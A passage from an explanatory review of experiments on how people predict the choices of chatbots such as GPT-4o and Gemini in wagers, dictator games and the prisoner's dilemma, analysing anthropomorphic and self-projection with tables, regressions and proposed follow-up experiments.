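| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57.3% | 51.2% | 10.1% | 0.130 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average | 50.6 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.078 |

Participants foresaw little of how GPT-4o would choose. It was far more patient than they were. They wanted about 300 tokens, twice the original payment, to wait an extra month, while GPT-4o would have accepted 175. It was also more generous, giving away almost half of each pot when a token was worth the same to both sides, while participants gave about 27%. Yet in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating benefits the other player, it nearly always defected.

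RPA measures where the average prediction lies relative to the average human choice and the AI's average choice:

RPA = 1 − |prediction − AI's choice| ÷ (|prediction − AI's choice| + |prediction − human choice|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction. RPA is 1 if the average prediction equals the AI's choice, 0 if it equals the human choice, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. In the dictator game with 100 tokens, people gave 27.3 on average and predicted that the AI would give 31.7, while the AI gave 48.9. The prediction is 17.2 tokens from the AI's choice, and the human and AI choices are 21.6 tokens apart, so RPA is 1 − 17.2/21.6, or 0.20.

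Across the nine tasks, RPA ranged from 0.078 to 0.204. To estimate how much these values depended on who was in the sample, the researchers resampled their participants at random 10,000 times and recalculated RPA each time. The 95% confidence intervals were all below 0.5, though the one for halved gifts reached 0.446.

Some participants may have asked a chatbot for help. The experiment's software recorded 33 participants (11%) copying text from the page at least once, and their predictions were more accurate on average than those of the others. Excluding these 33 lowers RPA in every task, to between 0.054 and 0.170.

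Individual errors were also larger than the averages show. When all tasks were converted to a scale of 0 to 100, a typical participant missed GPT-4o's choice by roughly 30 points. Frequent users of AI did no better than others.

### Whether people noticed part of the difference

In the model of projection set out earlier, an RPA of 0.20 means that people noticed a fifth of the difference between GPT-4o and the average human. Self-projection cancels out in the average, so the average prediction covers a fraction *r* of the distance from the human choice to the AI's, and RPA equals *r*. This interpretation works only if the average prediction lies between the two choices.

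In eight of the nine tasks, people's predictions differed from their own choices in the direction of the AI's actual choices. They expected the AI to be a little more patient and generous than they were, and a little less cooperative. The differences were small, and the published spreads and correlations suggest that three of them, for the 200-token wager, halved gifts and the guessing game, could be due to chance.

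In the wager with a 35% chance of winning, people's predictions shifted in the wrong direction. They staked 32.0 tokens and expected the AI to stake 36.5, but it staked 11.8. The 4.5-token shift is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is almost three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in such an average). If RPA accounted for direction, this wager would score 4.5 ÷ (11.8 − 32.0), or −0.22. Instead it scores 0.154, almost the same as the 200-token wager, where predictions shifted in the right direction. When the shift is in the wrong direction, a larger error raises the score. An average prediction of 60 would have been much less accurate than 36.5, but its RPA would have been 0.37.

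In both wagers, people expected the AI to be slightly bolder than they were, much as Hsee and Weber's students expected of an abstract stranger. That expectation was roughly right in the 200-token wager, where GPT-4o was much bolder than people, but wrong in the other, where it was much more cautious.

Even the moves in the right direction may owe little to knowledge of AI. He and colleagues later ran the experiment again with 300 other Americans, who predicted the choices of other participants and not those of a chatbot. These people were much more accurate. For example, they expected 56.3% of participants to cooperate, and 55.3% did. But in the giving tasks their predictions exceeded their own choices by about as much as the first group's had:

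| Gift | Prediction for the AI minus own choice | Prediction for other people minus own choice |
|---|---|---|
| From 100 | +4.4 | +3.8 |
| From 300 | +10.0 | +8.8 |
| From 100, doubled | +3.7 | +3.9 |
| From 100, halved | +1.8 | +3.2 |

The second group was older and gave less, so the comparison is rough. Still, people seem to expect others, whether human or machine, to be slightly more generous than they are themselves. Because GPT-4o happened to be very generous, this expectation makes it look as if people partly understood the AI.

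The results for patience and cooperation are better evidence that people expected an AI to choose differently from a person. The group predicting the AI's choices expected it to accept 18 tokens less for waiting than they wanted themselves, while the group predicting other people's choices expected a difference of only 6 tokens. The first group also expected the AI to cooperate 6 percentage points less often than they did, while the second expected other people to cooperate slightly more often than they did.

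These results may also arise because people who have no idea what a chatbot will do predict something near the middle of the scale. In every task except the guessing game, the average prediction lies between the human average and the midpoint of the permitted answers. The midpoint was 275 tokens for the later payment and 50% for cooperation, and people predicted 282 and 51%. In the 35%-chance wager, the midpoint was 50, which would explain why predictions rose there while the AI's choice was lower. In the guessing game, the human average and the prediction were both within two points of the midpoint. He and colleagues similarly suggest that people who find an AI's choices hard to predict may fall back on some simple default. If so, RPA probably overstates how much of the difference people noticed.

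Self-projection does not fully account for the group's error. If each participant had known exactly what GPT-4o would do and then shifted her prediction some way towards her own choice, the average prediction would also have ended up closer to the human average. But the strength of self-projection, ρ, and the fraction of the gap noticed, *r*, would then have added up to 1. The estimated sums were between 0.28 and 0.60, with confidence intervals entirely below 1 in all nine tasks, so participants' knowledge of the AI's behaviour was poor as well.

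The experiment does not explain why people expect a chatbot to behave like a human. Kevin He suggested, according to the University of Pennsylvania's news site Penn Today, that people may be extending to AI their habit of projecting onto other people, and that the marketing and design of AI products may add to the mistake. The experiment did not vary either factor, so it cannot separate these causes.

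### The same predictions against three other models

Participants did not know which chatbot they were predicting. He and colleagues therefore put the questions to three other commercial models: OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google did not provide the probabilities, so the researchers asked each Gemini model every question 1,000 times and averaged the replies. Only GPT-4o's answers affected participants' pay.

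These models are now outdated. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* lists 24 September 2025 as the retirement date of both Gemini 1.5 models, and by October 2026 Google was replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models' choices still help check how much the result depends on GPT-4o. The table gives each model's average choice, with RPA in brackets.

| Task | Own choice | Prediction | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
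|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager from 100 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 21.4 (0.230) | 100.0 (0.066) | 31.6 (0.479) |
| Wager from 200 | 91.8 | 96.8 | 99.9 (0.620) | 119.2 (0.184) | 100.0 (0.615) |
| Later payment | 300.5 | 282.3 | 224.4 (0.239) | 150.0 (0.121) | 165.0 (0.135) |
| Gift from 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 31.4 (0.938) | 88.9 (0.072) | 0.0 (0.122) |
| Gift from 300 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 122.5 (0.238) | 150.0 (0.144) | 25.7 (0.134) |
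| Gift doubled | 28.9 | 32.6 | 22.9 (0.275) | 100.0 (0.052) | 86.8 (0.064) |
| Gift halved | 27.9 | 29.7 | 27.9 (0.506) | 100.0 (0.025) | 17.6 (0.131) |
| Cooperation | 57.3% | 51.2% | 93.2% (0.128) | 0.0% (0.107) | 50.3% (0.876) |
| Guessing game | 50.6 | 48.6 | 33.8 (0.123) | 22.0 (0.072) | 33.0 (0.117) |

The models' choices varied widely. In the same task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wagered all its tokens and GPT-4o wagered 12. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 93% of the time, GPT-4o 10% and Gemini 1.5 Pro never. Given 100 tokens to share with a stranger, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the only one of the four to give away all its tokens when the recipient would get only half their value, which neither a selfish person nor one who wanted equal shares would do.

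Five of the 27 RPA values exceed 0.5, which means that the average prediction was closer to the model's choice than to people's own. These cases need not contradict anthropomorphic projection, because in all five the model had chosen much as people do. In one task, GPT-4o-mini gave 31.4 of 100 tokens, only 4 more than the average participant, while individual gifts had a standard deviation of 26. Participants usually overestimate other people's generosity slightly, which was enough to bring their average prediction very close to the model's choice and produce an RPA of 0.938.

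The pre-registered rule would exclude one of the five. GPT-4o-mini's halved gift differed from the human average by less than a tenth of a token, so the RPA of 0.506 is meaningless. (The rule would also exclude Gemini 1.5 Flash's choice in the 35%-chance wager for the same reason.) The other four barely pass, with gaps of about 0.15 standard deviations.

Low RPA values also need careful reading, because similar values can reflect opposite errors. RPA for cooperation is 0.128 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.130 for GPT-4o. People predicted that both models would cooperate less than they did themselves, but this adjustment was too small for GPT-4o and in the wrong direction for GPT-4o-mini. Among the comparisons that pass the rule, predictions moved away from the model's choice in three tasks for GPT-4o-mini and three for Gemini 1.5 Flash. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, they moved in the right direction in all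 nine, so RPA can be read as partial adjustment, though people covered only 2.5% to 18.4% of the distance between their own choices and the model's.

Participants gave only one set of predictions, so the same predictions are compared with each model's choices. These predictions were close to average human behaviour in every task, and their accuracy depends on the model. For example, expecting the AI to share 100 tokens roughly as people do was right for GPT-4o-mini but badly wrong for both Gemini models. He and colleagues note that people's predictions fitted the two smaller models better than the two larger ones, but with only two of each, this may be a coincidence.

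Because the models disagree, some of the participants' error may also come from not knowing which chatbot they were predicting. A sensible guess would then be somewhere in the middle of what different chatbots would do, and it would be wrong about any particular one. If the four models are weighted equally, the average AI would wager 41.2 tokens in the 35%-chance task. People predicted 36.5, about halfway between their own wager of 32.0 and that average. In the dictator game, the average AI would give 42.3 tokens, while people predicted 31.7. Calculated this way, RPA is between 0.09 and 0.49, still below 0.5 in every task. Equal weights are arbitrary, and many participants may have had ChatGPT in mind, but not knowing the model doesn't seem to explain most of the error.

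The experiment gives no fixed figure for how wrong people are about AI. He and colleagues say that newer models may behave more as people expect, which would shrink anthropomorphic projection even if people learned nothing. They think self-projection is more likely to last, because people with different tastes who each expect the same model to lean towards their own cannot all be right.

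## Whether predictions that follow one's own choices are a mistake

Participants differed widely in how much they expected GPT-4o to give away, and generous participants tended to predict larger gifts than selfish ones did. He and colleagues measured this tendency with a regression, which fits a straight line through a cloud of points, here one point for each participant:

prediction of the AI's choice = constant + slope × own choice

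The self-projection slope is how much a person's prediction rises when her own choice is one unit higher, and it estimates ρ in the model of projection. The slope would be 0 if people ignored their own tastes and 1 if they all expected the AI to choose exactly as they had. GPT-4o's actual choices don't enter the calculation, so the slopes would be the same if the researchers had compared the predictions with another chatbot's choices.

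The slopes were between 0.35 and 0.49 in eight tasks and 0.149 in the prisoner's dilemma. All nine are at least about five times their standard errors, so chance cannot explain them. The table also gives the slopes for the group that predicted other people's choices. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in predictions about the AI that is associated with people's own choices.

| Task | Slope, predicting the AI | Slope, predicting other people | R², predicting the AI |
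|---|---|---|---|
| Wager from 100 | 0.368 | 0.334 | 0.175 |
| Wager from 200 | 0.442 | 0.356 | 0.251 |
| Later payment | 0.459 | 0.568 | 0.241 |
| Gift from 100 | 0.347 | 0.551 | 0.120 |
| Gift from 300 | 0.435 | 0.579 | 0.184 |
| Gift from 100, doubled | 0.493 | 0.474 | 0.245 |
| Gift from 100, halved | 0.383 | 0.590 | 0.162 |
| Cooperation | 0.149 | 0.223 | 0.081 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average | 0.401 | 0.442 | 0.240 |

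In the 100-token dictator game, when one participant gives 10 tokens more than another, her prediction of what the AI will give is about 3.5 tokens higher. On the fitted line, a participant who keeps everything predicts that the AI will give 22 tokens, and one who gives half predicts 40. In the prisoner's dilemma, people can only cooperate or defect, so the slope is the difference between the two groups' predictions. Defectors expected the AI to cooperate 43% of the time, and cooperators expected 58%.

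These gaps are reliable, but they account for a modest part of people's errors. Participants' own choices explain 8% to 25% of the variation in their predictions, and the rest has other sources, including guesswork. In the 100-token dictator game, the typical error (root mean square) was 31 tokens. Removing the part of each prediction that follows the participant's own gift would reduce it to 30.

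The slopes may be somewhat too low, because people's choices are noisy. A participant who would normally give 25 tokens might type 35 in a hurry, and her prediction might not shift with the error. He and colleagues corrected for this by using each person's choices in related tasks to estimate her stable preference. The corrected slopes for the six wagers and gifts that people had played range from 0.41 to 0.55. The correction assumes that the related choices are linked to the prediction only through that preference. The researchers could check this assumption for the gifts, and they found reason to doubt it only for the doubled gift.

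### Predictions for a game that nobody had played

Some participants may have remembered their own choices and repeated them as predictions. They could not do this for the 200-token dictator game, which they had not played.

Their choices in other tasks still predicted their answers. Gifts in the four dictator games they had played explained 11% to 18% of the variation in predictions for the new game, while the two wagers explained 3.6% and 0.7%. People who gave away 10 percentage points more of the 100-token pot expected the AI to give about 4 points more of the 200-token pot, and the figure was almost the same for the 300-token game. Measured as shares of the pot, these slopes (0.42 and 0.44) fall within the range for games that people had played.

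Comparing the games that people did play makes simple copying even less likely. The amount a person gave from 300 tokens explained 13.7% of the variation in predictions about the 100-token game, slightly more than the amount they gave in the 100-token game itself (12.0%). If people had been repeating numbers they remembered, the amount they gave in the 100-token game should have been clearly the best predictor.

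He and colleagues take this as a sign that people project a general trait, such as generosity, and do not just repeat specific answers. That is plausible, but memory could also partly explain the result. A participant may remember that she gave away a quarter and apply the same fraction to a new pot. She also predicted choices in the other dictator games in the same part of the experiment, in random order. If her memory of her own gifts influenced those predictions, she may have chosen a prediction for the 200-token game that fell between them.

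### What a reasonable guesser would do

All participants were predicting the same number, so the slope would have been 0 if everyone had been right. In this sense the slope measures a mistake, and He and colleagues describe it as one.

Dawes's defence of people who use their own choices as evidence about others could still apply when they predict an AI's choices, but it needs one more step. Developers train LLMs on text that people wrote, so what people would do is some evidence of what a model will do. A person's own taste is some evidence of what people would do. If she knows little else, she should therefore predict a larger gift from the model when she is generous herself. The main question is then how much this reasoning can justify raising her prediction as her own generosity rises.

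He and colleagues did not calculate such a benchmark. The two benchmarks below are new calculations from their published figures. Both are lenient because they allow participants to treat the AI as if it were a randomly chosen human.

Dawes's calculation applies directly to the prisoner's dilemma, where it justifies a slope of 0.33 for someone who knows only her own choice. The observed slope of 0.149 is less than half that, and would be about right for someone who had also seen four other people's choices. Few participants can have seen that many in a game like this, so their predictions look cautious if anything.

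Gifts can take many values, which calls for a different calculation. Suppose that a participant, before considering her own taste, has a best guess of the average gift. Her uncertainty about that guess follows a bell curve with standard deviation τ. Individual gifts spread around the true average with standard deviation σ, which was 25.7 tokens in the 100-token game. Bayes's rule then tells her to move from her best guess towards her own gift by the fraction

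slope = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Putting in the observed slope of 0.347 gives τ = 25.7 × √(0.347 ÷ 0.653), or about 19 tokens. If her best guess was 30, she would not have been surprised to learn that people give 11 or 49 on average. For comparison, someone who thinks every average from 0 to 100 is equally likely has a standard deviation of 29.

An uncertainty of 19 tokens is high but not absurd for people who may never have heard of the dictator game. However, this game has the lowest slope of the eight tasks with numerical answers. When every task is converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the same calculation gives a required uncertainty of 19 to 27 points for the other seven. The doubled gift and the later payment require 27 points, which would mean that participants knew almost nothing about how generous or patient other people are.

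The defence is weaker if a participant doubts that the AI is much like a person. Suppose she thinks that its gift would rise by only 5 tokens if the human average rose by 10. Her own gift is then half as informative about the AI. To justify a slope of 0.347, she would have to be uncertain about the human average by 39 tokens, which is more than the 29 she would have if she knew nothing about it. The slope in the prisoner's dilemma would still be justified, since half of 0.33 is 0.167. For gifts, wagers and waiting, though, her reliance on her own taste is defensible only if she also assumes that the AI is very like a human being, and that assumption produces anthropomorphic projection.

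People who reasoned in Dawes's way should also rely less on their own choices when predicting an AI than when predicting other people. On average, participants did so only slightly. In each task, He and colleagues divided the slope for the AI by the slope for other people, and the ratios average 0.87. The slopes for the AI were between 25% and 37% lower for cooperation and for the three gifts that were not doubled. For the two wagers they were 10% and 24% higher, which could easily be chance. Participants may therefore have made some allowance for the AI not being human when they predicted its generosity, but none when they predicted its willingness to take risks. The two groups were not closely matched, so this pattern needs confirming.

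### Other explanations

Choices and predictions can also be correlated because people misunderstand a task. In the choice about waiting, the average participant wanted double the money to wait one extra month, perhaps because some people thought that naming a higher number would earn them a higher payment. Anyone who read the question this way would name a high number and expect the AI to do the same, projecting their reading of the question rather than their patience.

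Psychologists have found this mechanism at work in predictions about other people. In two of the studies in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, people who made different choices had interpreted the options differently, and people led to interpret them the same way tended to choose alike. The token tasks state every payoff in numbers, which leaves less room for interpretation than a question about wearing a sandwich board. Misreading one task also cannot explain why people's gifts in some dictator games predict their forecasts for another, unless they misread all the games in the same way.

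Participants may also have misunderstood whom the AI was acting for. The instructions included the phrase "asking the AI chatbot to make choices on the user's behalf", and participants could see that the researchers had given the chatbot no information about that user. But a participant who read quickly might have thought she was the user and assumed that a good assistant would do what she wanted. He and colleagues do not report a question that checked for this. Her prediction about GPT-4o would still have been wrong, but she would have been answering a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

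Habits in using number scales are a less likely explanation. Some people favour high numbers and others stay near the middle, which would link their choices to their predictions even if they gave no thought to the AI. Such a habit should also link answers across different kinds of task, so that people who wager a lot predict large gifts, but these links are weak. A person's choice in the other wager explained about 13% of the variation in predictions about wagers, while choices in the dictator games explained between 1% and 5%. He and colleagues write that all of these links are significant at the 1% level, but in their table several of those between gifts and wagers do not reach that level, and one is indistinguishable from zero. A habit that applies only to one kind of question, such as always splitting a pot in half, could still account for some of the slope.

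In the two games that depend on other players, the same belief may produce both a person's own choice and their prediction of the AI's. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people who chose zero in guessing games against LLMs did so because they expected the LLMs to choose zero. Participants in the study by He and colleagues played against other people, so their beliefs about AI gave them no reason to choose one number over another. But someone who thinks that players in general reason two steps ahead will pick 22 when guessing two-thirds of the average, and may expect an AI to reason two steps as well. This explanation does not apply to wagers or gifts, where nobody else's choice affects the result.

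The order of the experiment is harder to dismiss, because all participants made their own choices before predicting the AI's. According to the pre-registration, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions*, the researchers shuffled the tasks within each part but did not assign participants to separate conditions. The data therefore cannot show how much of the slope comes from having just committed to an answer.

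Research on predictions about other people suggests that making one's own choice first does not inflate the effect. Krueger and Clement cite the 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues as showing that the false consensus effect is relatively small when people give their own answers before estimating other people's. But in such studies, people typically agree or disagree with a statement and then estimate a percentage. In eight of the nine token tasks, the choice and the prediction are numbers on the same scale, so a participant's own number can serve as a starting point for her guess. The exception, the prisoner's dilemma, has the lowest slope. This is only weak evidence that participants use their own numbers as starting points, because a choice between two options gives little information about how strongly a person leans towards either, which alone could lower the slope.

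Which of these explanations is right may not matter to someone deciding whether to delegate. Daniel, who would put 20% of his savings into shares, will expect the agent to be more cautious than it is, whether he is projecting his taste or his reading of the word "invest". But the remedy depends on the explanation, since clearer instructions would help with a misreading but not with projected taste.

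### An experiment that could decide

A researcher can test whether people rely too much on their own choices by giving them a second piece of evidence of known value and comparing how much weight they give each. Economists have done this for predictions about other people. *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2012) calls a consensus effect truly false only if people give their own choice more weight than the choice of a randomly selected person from the same population.

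In an experiment in Bonn, students in groups of four each received €10. Each decided whether to hold a lottery, which took €2 from every member of the group and gave €10 to one of them at random. The students then estimated how many of the 12 people in the other three groups had chosen a lottery, and earned €15 for an exact answer. Before estimating, some students learned how many members of their own group had chosen one. All four members then had the same evidence, so if they weighted it equally, those who had chosen a lottery should have given the same estimates on average as those who had not.

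Other students learned only how much money they had ended up with, but from that they could work out how many other members had made the same choice. A student who had chosen a lottery and finished with €16 must have paid for two lotteries and won one of them (10 − 4 + 10 = 16), so exactly one other member had also chosen a lottery.

Engelmann and Strobel found that in nearly every group that received the count, students gave their own choice too little weight. In every group that had to work out the count, estimates leaned towards the students' own choices. A third set of students first gave an estimate without any information, and it leaned towards their own choice. Once they saw the count, they corrected it as fully as students who had not given an earlier estimate. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that people lean towards their own choices because they overlook evidence they have to look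 for, not because they are egocentric.

That conclusion conflicts with Krueger and Clement's finding that students weighted their own answer more than twice as heavily as another student's, even though they could see the other answer. Research on human targets therefore does not settle how people would use evidence about an AI.

The same design would work for an AI with small changes. After making her own choice in the 100-token dictator game, each participant would see the gift of one other participant, drawn at random, and then predict the AI's gift. The researcher would fit

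prediction = constant + *b* × own gift + *c* × other person's gift

A person who follows Dawes's logic has no reason to treat her own gift as better evidence than a stranger's, so *b* should equal *c*. For the reasoner who was uncertain by 19 tokens, both would be about 0.26. If *b* were clearly larger than *c*, the excess would be a bias that Dawes's argument could not justify.

A second group would see a few of the AI's own replies instead. This is a stricter test because the AI's past answers are much better evidence of its average than a person's own taste is. Suppose participants see five replies, and the AI's replies vary with a standard deviation of 10 tokens (an invented figure). The same reasoner's slope should then fall from 0.35 to about 0.03. If participants' slopes stayed near 0.35, lack of information could not explain them.

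To address the rival explanations, half the participants should predict before they choose, and all should answer a few questions that check whether they understood the task and knew whom the AI was acting for.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such an experiment or independently repeated the original one. The second experiment by He and colleagues found a similar pattern when people made predictions about other people, but it did not test predictions about an AI again. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) has some of the necessary elements, since participants chose between lotteries and AI agents chose between the same lotteries for them. But it was designed to compare agents that had seen a person's past choices with agents that had read the person's written description of their preferences.

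*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) is the closest to a replication. Its participants played a prisoner's dilemma, some with a partner labelled as an AI and others with a partner labelled as human. Under both labels, nearly half the participants cooperated and expected their partner to cooperate, and around a quarter defected and expected their partner to defect. This looks like projection, but participants were predicting the choice of the partner they were playing against, so some may have defected because they expected their partner to defect.

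*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people learn what others value, provides evidence against projection. Its 73 participants alternated between making choices and predicting another person's. None of the eight correlations between their own preferences and those implied by their predictions was significant, and the largest was 0.20. With so few participants, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.4, so the study cannot rule out moderate projection. It also tested predictions about people, not AI agents.

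*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* gives one hint of how people might respond to a sample of an AI's replies. Participants who saw evidence of an AI's accuracy changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes's rule prescribes. If people learned equally slowly about an AI's tastes, seeing its replies would reduce the self-projection slope but leave it well above 0.03.

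## When people expect an AI to differ from themselves

A person guessing what an AI will choose could ignore her own tastes and rely on her beliefs about machines. Many people think of computers as logical, consistent and free of feelings. If Ruth and Daniel both think this way, each should expect the agent to buy whatever offers the highest average return, because fear of losses would not affect it. They would then predict the same choice, and it would be riskier than what most people would choose for themselves. If they instead project their own preferences onto the agent, their predictions will differ, and the average prediction will be close to the average human choice.

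Much of the research on how people expect AI to differ from them concerns moral decisions. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reviews studies in which people thought AI lacked warmth and intuition, could not see what makes an individual case special, and tended to weigh little besides consequences. One of these studies, Bigman and Gray (2018), found that people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. People objected because they thought machines cannot fully think or feel.

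### Similar targets and different ones

In 2004 the psychologist Daniel Ames proposed that people project their own thoughts and wishes onto someone who seems similar to them, but rely on stereotypes about the person's group when the person seems different. A student guessing whether a classmate would enjoy a party asks herself whether she would, but if the guest is a retired general, she thinks about what generals are like. Ames's experiments, which varied how similar the other person seemed, supported this. Applied to AI, his rule implies that people will project onto a chatbot if they find it humanlike but not if they find it alien.

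Later results have given the rule little support. *Strategies for the inference of mental states* (Ishii and Takezawa, 2017) reports four replications of Ames's work. In all four, people projected whether or not the target seemed similar to them. Similarly, in He and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4o, people's own choices influenced their predictions about an AI almost as much as their predictions about other people. Participants also rated how far they agreed that AI makes decisions similar to those of humans. Their opinions varied widely, but self-projection did not vary much with their attitudes to AI. With 300 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

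In 2007, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of why people think of an animal, a god or a gadget in human terms. The first factor is that knowledge about humans, and above all about oneself, comes to mind easily (elicited agent knowledge). People start from this knowledge and then correct for whatever else they know about the target. They also think in human terms more readily when they need to explain or predict the target's behaviour (effectance motivation) and when they are lonely and want company (sociality motivation).

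Someone paid to predict an AI's wager has little to correct her first guess with unless she has watched an AI gamble. Loneliness probably affects how people see companion chatbots more than how they see an agent that moves savings. The system's appearance should matter too, because a humanlike one reminds people of what they know about humans. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that such designs make people see an AI as more human, with mixed effects on trust.

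This theory allows for stereotypes, because people can use their beliefs about machines to correct their guesses about an AI. Whether a correction makes a guess more accurate depends on whether the belief behind it is true.

### Playing a number game against LLMs

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes describe people who did seem to make such a correction. Seventy-two university students played "guess two-thirds of the average" in groups of three for a prize of £3 in April 2024. Each student played against two other students, and later against two LLMs, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against the LLMs. Half guessed lower against the LLMs, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by 7 points.

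Much of the difference came from students who guessed zero, the number players reach if everyone follows the reasoning to its end. Three students guessed zero against other students, and 11 did so against the LLMs. When asked why, six of the 11 said that LLMs could reason their way to zero or would know this kind of game. Four expected the LLMs to cooperate, because players who all pick the same number share the prize.

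Both models had in fact chosen 50, which is roughly what someone would choose without reasoning about the other players. The students who expected especially rational opponents had therefore corrected in the wrong direction. Their mistake didn't hurt their chances of winning, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. For example, if a student guesses 0, the average is 33.3 and two-thirds of it is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. The models were GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and each answered only once, so their choices are weak evidence about LLMs in general.

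The difference between 29 and 23 is also less certain than it looks, because every student played against humans first and people may guess lower with practice. In one of the four sessions, students played the comparable game against humans before any other. Excluding that session reduces the difference from 6 points to 4.1, which could be due to chance.

Even some of these students may have been projecting. Barak and Costa-Gomes used other rounds to identify students who were good at strategic reasoning. These included three of the six who credited LLMs with reasoning and three of the four who credited them with cooperation. A student who reasons her way to zero and expects an LLM to do the same may hold a stereotype about clever machines, or she may expect the LLM to think as she does and have a lower opinion of her fellow students.

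The online participants recruited by He and colleagues made no such distinction. They predicted that GPT-4o would guess 48.6 on average, and a separate group predicted 48.5 for other people. At first sight, 48.6 is a long way from the students' 23, but the two numbers measure different things. The students' 23 is their own guess, which should be lower than the number they expected from their opponents. If a student expects her two opponents to average *m*, and chooses *x* to match two-thirds of the group's average exactly, then

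*x* = 2/3 × (*x* + 2*m*)/3, so *m* = 7*x*/4

A guess of 29 then corresponds to an expected average of 51 from other students, and a guess of 23 corresponds to an expected average of 40 from the LLMs. These estimates are rough because some students probably guessed without doing this calculation. They suggest that the students expected about 40 from an LLM, while the online participants expected 49.

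The remaining difference has several possible causes. The students faced opponents trying to beat them, which draws attention to how clever an opponent is, whereas the online participants were predicting what an assistant would do for a busy user. The students also came mostly from quantitative subjects. The online participants guessed 50.6 on average when they played the game themselves, so many had probably not seen why a lower number is better and would hardly expect an AI to act on that reasoning. The students also faced both kinds of opponent within about an hour, and their instructions twice described the LLMs as "advanced". Finally, a choice in a game can reflect caution or confusion as well as belief, so a stated prediction is a more direct measure of what someone expects.

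### Fairness and moral decisions

"Expecting" something of an AI can also mean thinking it ought to behave in a certain way. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied this kind of expectation in two experiments with 2,658 people. In the first, 1,153 people in the UK considered ways of splitting £10 with a stranger and rated how socially appropriate it was to give each whole-pound amount from £0 to £10. Half rated splits made by a person, and the rest rated splits made by an LLM on a person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer in their group, so they had a reason to report what people in general consider appropriate.

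An equal split received the highest average rating in both groups, so people apply the same basic norm to an LLM as to a person. But they rated eight of the 11 possible splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when an LLM made them. The equal split's rating was about 0.2 points lower for an LLM on a scale from −1 to 1, or roughly a third of the distance between two neighbouring answers. An equal split isn't greedy, so people probably object in part to handing over the decision at all.

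In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated rejections in the ultimatum game, where both sides get nothing if the recipient turns down the offer. They thought it about as appropriate for an LLM to reject an offer as for a person. They were more willing to excuse someone for rejecting an LLM's offer than a person's, but only when the offer gave the recipient more than half. This again looks more like unease about a machine in that role than a belief that machines are mean.

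Norms of this kind are a poor guide to what people predict. GPT-4o gave nearly half, close to the norm, but participants on average predicted a gift of less than a third. Unequal treatment is not a direct measure of predictions either. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports that being seen as an AI is a disadvantage in bargaining, although the experiment used AI labels and no actual AI. People who treat a supposed AI worse may expect it to settle for less, or they may care less about what it receives.

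In two experiments with 5,639 people, Hüholt and Szech found that participants were willing to give moral decisions to an AI, the opposite of what we would expect if people see machines as cold. Participants chose between two real donations. The default would buy a mosquito net for one child, and the alternative would buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. Before choosing, they could hand over the decision to an AI or to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both of them.

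The first experiment had 800 participants, mainly students in Karlsruhe. When the delegate was an AI, 17% handed over the decision, compared with 6.75% when it was a human. In the second experiment, with about 3,900 Americans and 900 Germans, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18.3% when it was a human. Most people still decided for themselves. In the first experiment, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would make a better decision, but only 4% of those who chose a human gave that reason. People who chose a human more often said they wanted to pass on the responsibility (44%, against 19% for the AI).

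Hüholt and Szech suspected that the flattering view of AI was partly an excuse. To test this, in the second experiment they told some participants that the decision was real and others that it was hypothetical, and asked everyone how capable AI is of making such decisions.

| Delegate and decision | Share who delegated | AI's capability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, real | 29.7% | 2.81 |
| AI, hypothetical | 25.9% | 2.63 |
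| Human, real | 15.9% | 2.47 |
| Human, hypothetical | 20.7% | 2.47 |

People rated AI more highly when they had a real decision they could pass to it. They also attributed slightly more capacity for feeling to it (1.83 against 1.70 on a five-point scale), but not more capacity for planning. Participants were randomly assigned to the versions, so the groups should have held the same views beforehand. The effect on capability ratings is small, and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale. Participants gave their ratings after deciding, so it is unclear whether a better opinion of AI led them to delegate or only helped them justify delegating. Either way, if people's stereotype of AI changes when it becomes inconvenient, it is an unreliable basis for predicting what they will expect of an agent.

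No participant in these experiments had to predict which charity the AI would choose. Hüholt and Szech had trained their AI on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, but did not tell the other participants this. A participant who assumed that this AI would choose much as people do would therefore have been right.

### Whether both accounts can hold at once

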